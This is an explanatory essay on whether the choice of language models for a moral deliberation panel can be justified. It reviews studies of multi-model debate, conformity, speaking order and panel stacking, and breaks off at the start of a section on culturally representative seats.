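# Can the choice of language models for a moral deliberation panel be justified?

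## What a panel of language models is and when its membership is arbitrary

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developer, usually a company, trains it on a very large body of writing to predict how a passage continues, then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers use different writing and reward different answers, so two models can respond differently to the same moral question. Developers release models in series, called families, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama.

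A panel is a set of language models that deliberate together on a question. Computer scientists built panels mainly to get more accurate answers to problems with known solutions, but researchers and companies now also put moral questions to them. In *You are a doctor at a top hospital*, a page from the company Opper's public "AI Roundtable" service, four models consider the case of a doctor who could save five patients by withholding a medicine from a sixth. The service publishes one joint answer, a unanimous refusal.

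Someone has to choose the panel's models from the many available, and the dilemma does not determine which ones to use. Experiments suggest that a different selection can produce a different verdict, so the worth of a panel's verdict depends partly on whether that person had a good reason for the selection.

### How a panel reaches a verdict

A 28-year-old British man wrote to the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people ask strangers to judge their conduct, about a quarrel with his girlfriend. She wanted them to visit Disneyland in Florida and called it a dealbreaker. He did not want to go and wanted to keep his savings for moving house. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, gave this dilemma to a panel of three models as part of a study of 1,000 dilemmas from the forum. The verdict had to be one of five: the writer is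 at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post leaves out decisive information.

Gemini 2.0 Flash answered first and blamed the girlfriend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which received the dilemma and Gemini's answer, blamed nobody because the couple wanted different things. GPT-4.1 received both answers and gave the same verdict as Claude. Because the verdicts differed, the debate went to a second round, in which all three models repeated their verdicts with new arguments. In the third round, Gemini blamed both partners, on the ground that the man had not looked for a compromise. In the fourth, it blamed nobody, and the debate ended in consensus.

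The transcript doesn't show whether Gemini changed its verdict because of the arguments or because the other two models disagreed with it. Across all their debates, Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate each model's inertia (its tendency to repeat its earlier verdict) and conformity (its tendency to adopt verdicts that other members have already given). Gemini had the weakest inertia of the three, so changing its verdict here was at least typical of it.

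Designers run panels in several ways. The models may answer one after another, as they did here, or all at once, in which case no model receives another's verdict until the next round. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues had five models vote privately on 1,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes, then debate for up to five rounds in random order. The models agreed unanimously on 364 dilemmas at once and on 947 by the end, and stayed deadlocked on the other 53. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) let three models exchange messages of about seven words each for up to ten rounds, and in most of their studies then asked each model for a private revised answer. A designer can also count votes instead of seeking consensus.

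The way a debate ends can strongly affect whether a panel reaches consensus. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), three rounds of plain debate produced full consensus in only 6% of cases. The figure rose to 95% when the researchers merged the members' requested changes into one proposal and made each member accept or reject it. Much of that agreement came from the procedure. The stopping rule and the panel's membership are both free parameters, meaning settings that the question does not fix, that the designer can choose, and that can change the result.

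### Models and the parts they play

Choosing the members involves two separate decisions. One is which underlying models to use. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral judgment in health care, tested 12 models from five families. It ran seven of them both with and without an extended reasoning step, which made 19 configurations. The 12 models allow 220 different three-member panels, and the 19 configurations allow 969. A panel can also consist of copies of a single model. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, built pairs and trios this way from each of six models. For all six, copies in discussion rated directly harming one person to help many as more acceptable than the same model did alone.

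The other decision is which persona, or role, if any, the designer instructs each model to play, such as a Kantian philosopher or a nurse. Sachdeva and van Nuenen assigned no personas. Zohny's (2025) ADEPT system, described in *Simulating Ethics*, instead used one OpenAI model, o3, for every member of the panel and varied only the personas.

Zohny's case is a hospital system in England with 32 ventilators and 58 patients who will need one within 72 hours. The panel had to recommend one of four rules:

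- The reallocation rule gives ventilators to the patients likeliest to survive, reassesses them every 48 hours, and lets a triage committee take the machine from a patient who is getting worse.
- The lottery rule ranks patients in the same way but breaks a tie for the last machine by a lottery, weighted towards people from deprived areas and health-service staff.
- The one-shot rule allocates each machine once and forbids withdrawal for another patient's sake.
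- The key-worker rule is the reallocation rule with extra points for essential workers.

Six personas made opening statements, rebutted one another and voted by secret ballot. Zohny then replaced two of them and ran the debate again.

| Persona | Outlook | Debate 1 | Debate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Non-discrimination | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Bedside practice | Reallocation | Lottery |
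| Consequentialist | Best overall results | Reallocation | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Good character | Lottery | One-shot |
| Catholic bioethicist | Sanctity of life | Lottery | Not seated |
| Care ethicist | Relationships and trust | Lottery | Not seated |
| Legal arbiter | Statute and case law | Not seated | Lottery |
| Deontologist | Universal duties | Not seated | One-shot |

The lottery rule won by four votes to two both times, but only the disability-rights advocate voted for it in both debates. Three of the four continuing personas changed their votes. The paper's abstract counts four changed positions, but its vote records show three. The arguments also changed. In the first debate, the case for the lottery rested on the wrongness of intentional killing, trust between families and carers, and bias in the survival scores against disabled people. In the second, the legal arbiter's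 claim was that no English authority supports withdrawing a ventilator solely to give it to someone else. The nurse and consequentialist personas both switched to the lottery. The consequentialist had earlier estimated that reallocation would produce six to nine extra survivors, and now weighed lawsuits, lost public trust and staff departures against that benefit. Zohny finds this new arithmetic "adaptively convenient" because the persona never explained where the figures came from.

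The swap may not explain all of this. Zohny reports only one debate per panel, and the model was set to vary its output from run to run, so rerunning the first panel unchanged might also have moved some votes. Zohny also points out that o3 may lean towards compromises that look fair, whatever part it is playing. If so, the stable result, a majority for the lottery both times, reflects one model's inclination rather than agreement between ethical theories. The only way to check is to run the same personas on other models.

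A choice of personas is easier to defend than a choice of models. A hospital must obey the law, so a legal persona is an obvious choice for its panel, and critics can read the persona's written specification and object to it. A model with no assigned role has no comparable statement of the view it brings.

### What a panel is for

Zohny built ADEPT to find arguments. In *Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post about the system, he describes it as a laboratory for moral reasoning, not an oracle. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), which has a similar aim, the designers put personas for care ethics, deontology and pragmatism into students' discussions. When the goal is to find arguments, the panel's vote hardly matters. A panel does badly when it misses a consideration, and the designer can fix this by running another debate that includes the missing perspective.

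Other panels are meant to give evidence about what is right. The best case for using panels this way comes from questions with checkable answers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had trios of models from three developers estimate the number of small disks in a jar. The estimate a trio agreed on had a lower error than the average of its members' separate guesses (0.164 against 0.195, as a squared error on a logarithmic scale). Trios made of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. On a question like this, a designer can defend a choice of members by comparing the panel's estimates with the actual number of disks.

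Moral questions offer no such count, so researchers have used substitutes. Todorov and colleagues compared their panel with the preferences of the millions of people who took part in the Moral Machine, an online experiment on self-driving cars. The average gap between models and people grew from 0.209 before debate to 0.315 after it. This counts against the panel only if popular preference is the right standard, and the researchers treat it as a comparative measure, not an absolute one. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) instead uses a consensus among the models as the standard. Its method pools several models' moral scores into that consensus, then adjusts the models that persistently disagree with it. But the consensus depends on which models are pooled, so the method presupposes that the choice of models is justified.

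A third purpose is to issue a recommendation that others should accept. *Agents on the Bench* (2024) describes a panel of models that decides criminal sentences, in which a presiding model judges when the panel has reached consensus. A defendant might grant that the panel is usually accurate and still ask why these models should decide the case. This question is about legitimacy, meaning whether a decision gives people reason to accept it even if they disagree with its content.

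Different purposes can call for different members. An eccentric model may be the most useful member of a panel meant to find arguments, but a liability on a panel whose majority view is meant to count as evidence.

### When a choice of panel is arbitrary

People who call a panel arbitrary may be making quite different complaints. The mildest is that no reason favours this panel over another. Todorov and colleagues chose Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek to span American and Chinese developers and so reduce shared biases, and they had confirmed in pilot runs that these models returned answers in the required format. Those are sensible reasons, but they would probably support many other sets of five just as well. This is harmless if all those sets would return the same verdict, but otherwise the verdict depends partly on which set happened to be chosen.

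The problem is more serious when the result influences the choice of panel. A designer who tries several panels and reports the one whose verdict they like has a reason for the choice, but the verdict then reflects the designer's preferences. This can also happen in good faith. A designer may drop a model because its answers look odd, when they look odd only because the designer disagrees with them.

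The choice of models is also arbitrary if the reason for it has nothing to do with the question. A chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Even if the coach applies this rule consistently, the choice is arbitrary because the colour does not help the team to win. Whether a reason is relevant depends on the goal. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues picked small, inexpensive models of comparable capability, which suits an experiment that compares ways of combining answers. Low price would be a poor reason for choosing models if a patient's ventilator depended on the panel's verdict.

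How much arbitrary membership matters depends on how the panel is used. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single arbitrary decision does not wrong anyone merely by being arbitrary. They think the moral problem arises when one system's criteria govern a whole sector, so that the same people lose out everywhere. By that reasoning, a researcher's one-off panel needs little defence, but a panel whose verdicts every hospital adopted would need a great deal.

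### Four tests for a selection rule

A designer can answer these complaints by stating a selection rule, which is a procedure for choosing a panel from the pool of all eligible models. A justified rule passes four tests.

1. It gives a reason relevant to the panel's purpose. Seating the models whose names come first in the alphabet fails.
2. It picks out a definite panel. "Take a diverse group of leading models" fails, because dozens of panels fit the description.
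3. A designer can apply it before knowing the verdict. "Seat the models that answer this dilemma most sensibly" fails.
4. It does not give a different verdict after a trivial change in the pool. Seating every eligible release fails if one developer's minor update adds a vote and tips the outcome.

A critic can usually test the rule for relevance, definiteness and timing by reading it. Testing it for stability generally requires experiments, because someone has to change the pool and run the panel again.

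The tests can be applied to Sachdeva and van Nuenen's panel. They chose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because these companies deploy the most widely used assistants. From each, they took the most advanced model that answers without an extended reasoning step and whose training data ended before the forum posts appeared. Popularity is a relevant reason for choosing models in a study of how popular assistants behave in debate. The rule is also close to definite, and it doesn't refer to any verdict. Stability is harder to judge. The researchers say that newer releases have already superseded their models and that the findings may not carry over, but replacing a whole generation of models is hardly a trivial change. The rule would be harder to justify for a panel meant to settle who deserves blame in the Disneyland quarrel, since an assistant's popularity is weak evidence that its moral verdicts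 are right.

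## The view that a panel can be picked to suit a conclusion

A designer who chooses five models out of 20 has thousands of possible panels, and could probably defend many of them. A sceptic will say that the designer can therefore pick a panel to suit a conclusion, which makes the verdict worthless as evidence. Nobody seems to have published this argument about moral panels, so this section reconstructs it from work on a related problem, the use of language models to label research data.

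1. For a given moral question, many different panels are defensible.
2. Those panels do not all return the same verdict.
3. Nothing in the question favours one of them over the rest.
4. So whoever picks the panel can pick the verdict.

A designer can pick a panel to suit a conclusion, though most presumably choose in good faith. Someone who reads only the published verdict cannot tell whether the panel was rigged.

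Social scientists have quickly taken to using language models to label texts, for instance by political ideology, and then running statistical tests on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They call each combination of model, prompt wording and other settings a configuration. They define risk as the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable configuration leads to a false conclusion, and they call a particular false conclusion feasible if at least one reasonable configuration produces it. Both definitions also apply to panels.

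The risk of an honest researcher reaching a wrong conclusion was about 31% for the best models. A dishonest researcher could usually have got the result they wanted. By choosing among the tested models and a handful of prompt wordings, they could have reported an effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed, and reversed the direction of 68.3% of the real effects.

The choice of model alone can change a study's conclusion. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares measures that models from different companies extracted from the same earnings calls, in which firms discuss their results with investors. The estimated link between a firm's climate risk and the market's later reaction ranged from −0.4 to +0.2 depending on the model, and only one of the seven estimates, based on Alibaba's Qwen, was statistically significant.

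Baumann and colleagues could call a conclusion false because they had human labels to check it against, but a moral question usually has no agreed answer. The sceptic can still object without one. If two defensible panels give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong, and the designer's choice of panel has determined which answer the public sees.

### Counting the panels

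Suppose a pool of 20 models splits eleven to nine on a question with two possible answers. A panel of five models from the pool votes once, without debate, and the majority wins.

There are 15,504 ways to choose five models from 20. A panel returns the pool's majority view if it includes at least three of the 11 models that hold it. Exactly three of the 11 are on 5,940 panels (165 ways to choose the three, times 36 ways to choose the other two), four are on 2,970, and five are on 462. That makes 9,372 panels, or 60%. The remaining 6,132 return the opposite verdict.

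| Split in the pool | Panels giving the majority view | Panels reversing it | Share reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 9 | 9,372 | 6,132 | 40% |
| 15 to 5 | 14,378 | 1,126 | 7% |
| 18 to 2 | 15,504 | 0 | 0% |

The last column corresponds to Baumann and colleagues' risk, with the pool's majority standing in for the truth, though that majority may be mistaken. When the split is 15 to 5, the risk is low but a reversal is still feasible. Someone who drew five panels at random would have a 69% chance of seeing the same majority verdict every time, and might conclude that the choice of members made no difference. But a designer who wanted the other verdict could choose from 1,126 panels that give it. When the split is 18 to 2, no panel of five can reverse the majority, because the minority cannot fill three seats.

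The designer can also work out the verdict of all 15,504 panels without trying each one, by querying each of the 20 models once to learn how it would vote. With an 11 to 9 split, the designer could even arrange a unanimous verdict for the minority view, since 126 panels consist entirely of models that hold it.

The share of panels that return the majority view rises slowly as seats are added, from 60% with five seats to 63% with seven. A designer can still pick a panel that reverses that view with any odd number of seats up to 17.

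A sensible-looking restriction may not help either. Suppose the 20 models come from five companies, four from each, and the designer must pick one model per company. This cuts the number of possible panels to 1,024. If one company's models favour the majority view by three to one and the other companies' models divide evenly, 608 of these panels return the majority view and 416 return the opposite view, almost the same proportion as before.

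### How real models divide

Whether actual models divide 11 to 9 or 18 to 2 depends on the dilemma. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, put ten dilemmas to 23 models from six families. Each dilemma set two values against each other and offered two ways for an AI assistant to respond. In one, a user with little savings asks for help writing a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The assistant can write the letter at once, which respects the user's autonomy, or first go through the user's finances and options. The researchers used 21 wordings of each dilemma and counted only choices that stayed the same when the order of the options was reversed.

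In the resignation case, 98.4% of the counted choices favoured going through the options first. In a case about replacing chemotherapy with an alternative treatment, 99.1% favoured honesty over autonomy. But in a conflict between safety and honesty, the choices split 51.7% to 48.3%. The more popular side took more than 85% of choices in six of the ten dilemmas and between 51% and 70% in the other four. So some cases do support the sceptic's argument, though they are probably not the majority.

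These figures are shares of all the models' pooled choices, not counts of models. A near-even share could mean that the models form two camps, or that individual models change their answers with the wording. A designer who picks the models could reliably steer the verdict only if the camps were stable.

The rule for entering the pool can matter as much as the choice of panel. When Mitic and colleagues kept only the newest model of each family, the share choosing honesty over safety fell from 48.3% to 28.6%. On another dilemma, between safety and equity, the share choosing safety rose from 38.6% to 51.0%, a narrow majority. A designer who could not choose the five models on the panel could still affect the result by deciding whether older releases were eligible.

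Disagreement is also easy to provoke. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve its IT costs. The researchers then compared how 12 models from four companies responded. On more than 220,000 of the requests, at least two models differed significantly, and on more than 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially. These figures suggest that someone looking for a question that divides a panel could easily find one, but they don't show how often ordinary moral questions divide models, because the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict.

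### How one member can outweigh its vote

The calculations so far apply to panels whose members each cast one fixed vote. In a debate, members can revise their answers, and a model that seldom does so may have far more influence than its one vote would give it. The fullest evidence on moral questions comes from Sachdeva and van Nuenen, whose panel debated the Disneyland quarrel. They gathered 3,272 posts from the forum and kept the 1,000 that most divided human commenters. In one group of experiments, they paired the models and had both answer at the same time, for up to four rounds.

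The models' verdicts differed before any exchange. GPT-4.1 found the writer not at fault in 79% of dilemmas when paired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 85% when paired with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude did so in about 55% and Gemini in about 51%. Gemini blamed the writer alone in roughly a third of dilemmas, and GPT-4.1 in about 4%. The models also differed in how often they changed their first verdict.

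| Pair | Agreed in the first round | Deadlocked after four rounds | Dilemmas in which each model revised its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | 66.1% | 9.4% | GPT 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 of the 1,000 dilemmas. They eventually agreed on 290 of these and stayed deadlocked on 174. GPT changed its verdict in only six debates, so at least 284 of the 290 agreements (98%) were on GPT's initial verdict. The same calculation for GPT and Claude gives at least 214 of 245 (87%). Although each model had one vote, the large majority of resolved disagreements in both pairs ended on GPT's initial verdict.

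The same logic applies to larger panels that require consensus. Suppose two members of a panel of three agree, and the third disagrees and never revises its verdict. An immediate vote would go two to one against the third member. If the panel must reach consensus, the debate can end only in the third member's verdict or in deadlock. A designer who knew which model never revised, and which verdicts it tended to give, could choose it to steer the panel toward those verdicts.

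GPT may still have been right to hold its position. A model that starts with the better answer should keep it, and the revision rates do not show whether a model kept its answer through good judgement or stubbornness.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen's estimates of inertia and conformity come from a statistical model. It gives the log-odds that a panel member returns a particular verdict in a particular round (the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not). The log-odds are a sum of five terms:

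- the member's general leaning towards that verdict
- the degree to which the dilemma invites it
- an inertia term, which applies only if the member gave the same verdict in the previous round
- a conformity term for each time the verdict came up in earlier rounds
- a second conformity term for each member that has already given the verdict in the current round

The table converts the last three terms into odds ratios, the factors by which they multiply the odds. A ratio of one means no effect. The DeepSeek row comes from further debates with an open model from the Chinese company of that name.

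| Model | Own verdict in the previous round | Each such verdict in earlier rounds | Each such verdict already given in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.87 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

When models answer simultaneously, only the first two columns apply. GPT's own previous verdict multiplied the odds of repeating it by 8.31, while each earlier verdict for a rival answer multiplied the odds of that answer by 1.30. It would take about eight such verdicts to cancel GPT's inertia and about four to cancel Claude's, but a single opponent in a four-round debate can give three at most. A workshop version of the study, *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*, describes GPT as two to three times more resistant to change than the other models.

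Like GPT, DeepSeek rarely revised its verdicts and usually found the writer not at fault, in about 91% of dilemmas. Replacing one with the other would change a panel less than replacing either with Gemini. But DeepSeek responded to other members' verdicts in the opposite way to GPT. Each member that had already given a particular verdict in the current round halved the odds that DeepSeek would give the same one.

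The choice of model can matter even between two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The smaller version, with eight billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), revised its verdict in 45% of dilemmas, more than any other model. Yet its debates ended in deadlock 28 to 31% of the time, against 8 to 15% for the version with 70 billion, because the small model often kept switching without settling on its opponent's verdict. A designer who avoids models that rarely change their verdicts, for fear that they will dominate, may end up with a panel that often fails to agree.

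### Separating membership from speaking order

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran debates in which the models answered one after another. Nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round when Claude spoke first and GPT second, but only about 40% did when GPT spoke first. The models and the dilemmas were the same in both orders, so the choice of models cannot explain the difference.

The last column of the table above explains this. Another member's earlier verdict in the same round multiplied GPT's odds of giving the same verdict by 9.20, but barely changed Claude's. So GPT usually went along with Claude when it spoke second. GPT was the member least likely to change its verdict in simultaneous debate, yet the most likely to conform in sequential debate. A model's influence depends partly on the procedure, so it can't be assumed to carry over from one panel to another.

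With all three models on the panel, nearly every debate ended in consensus, but the speaking order affected which verdict the models agreed on. When GPT spoke first and Claude third, the panel found the writer not at fault in more than 70% of dilemmas. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. A designer can therefore choose the speaking order as well as the models. Five models can speak in 120 orders, so the 15,504 possible panels from the pool of 20 become about 1.86 million combinations of panel and order.

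An experimenter can attribute a change in the verdict to the panel's membership only by keeping the speaking order fixed, averaging over all orders, or having the models answer simultaneously. The simultaneous pairs meet this standard. They all used the same dilemmas and instructions, but they differed in their opening verdicts, how often they deadlocked, and which member gave way.

Debate instructions alone affected Gemini's verdicts. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked Gemini for its verdicts outside any debate, it found the writer not at fault in about 27% of dilemmas. When the instructions announced a debate, it did so in about 51%, before it had received another model's verdict. Its solo verdict matched its opening verdict in the debate in only about 54% of dilemmas. The plan of querying 20 models and then stacking the panel would have worked poorly with Gemini, unless the designer queried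 it under debate instructions.

GPT's overall shares barely moved between the two conditions, but about one in seven of its individual verdicts changed. Some of this is ordinary variation, because the researchers set the models to vary their output from run to run. They ran each debate only once and warn that individual dilemmas could come out differently if repeated. The pattern over 1,000 dilemmas is reliable enough, but if two panels disagree about one dilemma, the difference may be due to chance. Running each panel several times would help show whether it is. This complicates the sceptic's argument, which requires defensible panels to disagree for reasons that a designer can exploit. It doesn't help the designer much either, because a verdict that changes when the same panel runs twice is weak evidence.

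### What happens when the members change

The pairs show that models behave differently in debate, but they don't directly measure how many verdicts would change if a designer swapped a panel's members. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a non-moral task, deciding which of two answers to a user's request is better. Each of four model families (Llama, Qwen, Google's Gemma and 01.AI's Yi) answered 194 requests and judged every pair of answers in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments.

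They compared other panels with a balanced one that gave all four model families a seat. When one judge came from the same family as one of the competing answers, 18.5% of outcomes changed. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. Panels drawn from a single family had the largest effect, changing between 22.1% of outcomes for Qwen and 58.3% for Gemma.

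Favouritism is part of the explanation. Judges from all four families supported their own family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Awuni and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this to build a panel that favours one family. This favouritism would not arise in a dilemma about ventilators, where the panel isn't judging any model's work. Gemma's figure has a different cause. Gemma reversed its choice in 78.8% of pairs when the answers swapped places, so it was mostly choosing by position. The 18.5% is good evidence that membership can change outcomes, but a poor estimate of how often it would change moral verdicts.

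Discussing a moral question can move a panel away from its members' separate views, and how far depends on the model. Keshmirian and colleagues had copies of one model discuss a dilemma. Discussion raised the odds of a rating more accepting of harm for the greater good about fivefold for Gemma 3 and less than twofold for GPT-4.1. For GPT-4.1, the effect was significant only in groups of three. The shift appeared only in dilemmas where someone must harm a person directly, such as by pushing them, rather than indirectly, such as by flipping a switch.

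This evidence only partly supports the sceptic. The designer has another way to influence the result, since a panel of Gemma 3 would probably end up further from its starting point than a panel of GPT-4.1. The outcome of a debate may also differ from what a count of solo verdicts would predict. But all six models moved in the same direction, so part of the shift would presumably occur whichever of them the designer chose. Keshmirian and colleagues leave the effect of a group's make-up to further research.

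Zohny's ADEPT experiment left open whether the same personas would behave differently on another model. Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, tested this with a different case, using the twelve jurors from the film *12 Angry Men*, who consider whether a young man murdered his father. In the film, eleven jurors at first want to convict, and the twelfth gradually persuades them to acquit. Ersoz ran the deliberation nine times with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing every juror and nine times with Meta's Llama 4 Scout, using three versions of the instructions.

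| Instructions | Mean vote changes per run, GPT-4o | Mean vote changes per run, Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors start at 11 to 1 for conviction | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No starting vote | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Start at 11 to 1, with advice to keep an open mind | 1.0 | 6.0 |

The jury failed to reach unanimity in 17 of the 18 runs. In the other run, Llama jurors with no assigned starting vote acquitted. The choice of model clearly affected how the jurors behaved. Advice to keep an open mind tripled the number of vote changes for Llama but had no effect on GPT-4o. The verdicts differed much less, with one acquittal in nine Llama runs and none in nine GPT-4o runs. With only three runs for each version, that difference could easily be luck. Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o was rigid because OpenAI relied more heavily on human feedback in training, but two models are too few to establish this, particularly when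 OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its training.

All these experiments used models that their developers have since replaced. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were followed by GPT-5 and its successors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by Claude 4, Gemini 2.0 by Gemini 2.5 and 3, Llama 3.1 by Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 by Qwen 3, and Gemma 2 by Gemma 3, and several of those replacements are now out of date. The odds ratios above describe particular releases, so the finding that GPT-4.1 was inert does not establish that the newest GPT model is. Newer models may also behave differently because many of them work through a problem at length before answering, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen's three did not. Newer models still seem to disagree with one another, however. The pool that Mitic and colleagues audited includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest models, one from each family, divided almost evenly over safety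 and equity.

### The reasons designers give

The sceptic's claim that nothing favours one defensible panel over another would fail if designers' reasons led to a single panel. Their published reasons are usually brief. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose their models because they were widely used, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues chose theirs for low cost and similar ability. Keshmirian and colleagues tested "six popular LLMs". Ersoz writes that his pairing of GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout is "not arbitrary", because they represent the two dominant approaches to building models, closed and open.

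A medical study gives a typical combination of reasons for its choice of jury models. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, compared ten models' diagnoses of patients at a South African hospital with the ward doctors' diagnoses. A jury of three models scored all the diagnoses against the conclusions of specialist panels. The researchers chose the jurors from different companies "for diversity" and for "consistency with earlier LLM Jury evaluations". They add that two newer models came out too late to use.

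These reasons suit the studies that used them. A researcher who wants to compare new results with old ones, for example, should keep the same jury. But most of the reasons only narrow the choice to a type of panel, and the designer must still choose among panels of that type. Bassett and colleagues evaluated diagnoses from ten models made by four companies, and 50 trios of those models would meet the requirement that each juror come from a different company. Consistency with earlier work does identify a specific jury, but whoever chose the earlier jury faced the same problem.

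A model's wide use and low price have little to do with whether it gets moral questions right. Choosing models from different companies is more relevant, since it might keep the panel from repeating one developer's mistakes, but only if the companies' models make different mistakes.

Awuni and colleagues justify their exclusion of a fifth family, Falcon, more carefully. They had planned to include it but dropped it because it declared a tie in 88.5% of its judgments, against an average of 3.4% for the others. They set the exclusion criteria before calculating the scores they were studying, and they also report the results with Falcon included, so readers can see that they did not drop Falcon for spoiling the finding. Taking the same precautions with moral panels would address much of the suspicion that their members are picked to suit a conclusion.

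### Where the choice makes no difference

Defenders of panels can reply that every method involves choices. A pollster chooses the wording of a question and the size of the sample, but few people conclude from this that a pollster can get any result they like. A choice is a problem only if another defensible choice would have changed the result.

The choice of jurors made little difference in Bassett and colleagues' jury. Each of the three jurors gave GPT-5.1's diagnoses the highest average score and the ward doctors' diagnoses the lowest, so any one or two of them would have put the same systems at the top and bottom. Their full rankings were also very similar, with a median correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Unlike a moral panel, though, the jurors had something close to an answer key, because they were comparing each diagnosis with one that specialists had already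 agreed on.

When all the models on a panel agree about a moral dilemma from the start, the designer cannot change the verdict by leaving some of them out. Todorov and colleagues' five models agreed on 364 self-driving car dilemmas before any debate, so a vote among any three of them would have given the same answers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's pairs of models agreed immediately more than half the time, even on forum posts selected because they divided people.

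The sceptic can accept all of this and reply that people usually convene a panel because a case is hard, and models are more likely to divide on hard cases. In Baumann and colleagues' labelling tasks, the strongest predictor of a false conclusion was how close a result lay to the threshold for statistical significance, and near that threshold the error rate approached 70%. An 11 to 9 split on a panel is similarly close, so small choices can change the outcome.

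The reply limits the sceptic's argument without refuting it. No choice of panel will reverse the verdict when the pool is nearly unanimous, but the designer can often choose the outcome when the pool is closely divided. In that case, a defender who believes that the choice made no difference has to show it, for example by running other panels and reporting their verdicts. Preregistration, a public commitment to the procedure before anyone can know the result, would instead remove the opportunity to choose the outcome. Baumann and colleagues recommend it for labelling studies.

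A more ambitious defence would argue that the purpose of consulting a panel may give a reason to favour one panel over another, even though the question itself does not. A dilemma about ventilators, for example, doesn't indicate which language models should consider it. If the purpose left only one defensible panel, or several that all reached the same verdict, the designer could no longer choose the conclusion by choosing the members.

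## The view that seats should represent the cultures models were trained in

Some panels give verdicts meant for people in many countries, where moral views differ. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, draw on the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries rated whether 19 actions, such as divorce, euthanasia and tax cheating, can be justified. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* that Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans did, and corporal punishment more justifiable. If every model on a panel comes from an American company and leans towards American views, the panel could condemn corporal punishment unanimously without any member defending it as many Chinese people would. Reserving seats for models from different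 training cultures, meaning the societies whose writing and human evaluators shaped them, should correct this.

Nobody seems to have defended exactly this rule for moral panels, so the case here is a reconstruction. Todorov and colleagues came close when they picked American and Chinese models to reduce shared biases. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that ideological neutrality may be impossible, so anyone who chooses a model for legal, political or cultural work should weigh its stance alongside its cost and accuracy. They cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wants democracies to let rival viewpoints compete instead of suppressing their differences. By the same reasoning, a designer who seats only American models has already favoured one range of viewpoints, and seating models from several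 cultures would at least bring others into the debate.

### What the proposal needs

The designer must name the population the panel represents, find models that represent each part of it, and decide how many seats each part gets.

Which population the seats should represent depends on whom the verdict affects. Zohny's ventilator rules would apply to patients in England, so a seat for a Chinese model would represent few of the people affected. These patients differ by religion, age and class, but developers do not train a separate model for each group. The proposal better suits questions that affect people in many countries, such as whether an AI assistant with users worldwide should encourage someone to put a career before an elderly parent.

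The designer must also decide how many seats each culture gets. Suppose a panel of five represents the United States and China. China has about four times as many people, so allocating seats by population would give China four and the United States one. Five seats can't be split equally, and whichever country gets three can outvote the other. If the models voted along national lines, the designer could determine the verdict by choosing the seat rule.

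The proposal makes the factual assumption that a model made in China represents people in China, at least better than an American model does.

### Whether Chinese models answer like Chinese people

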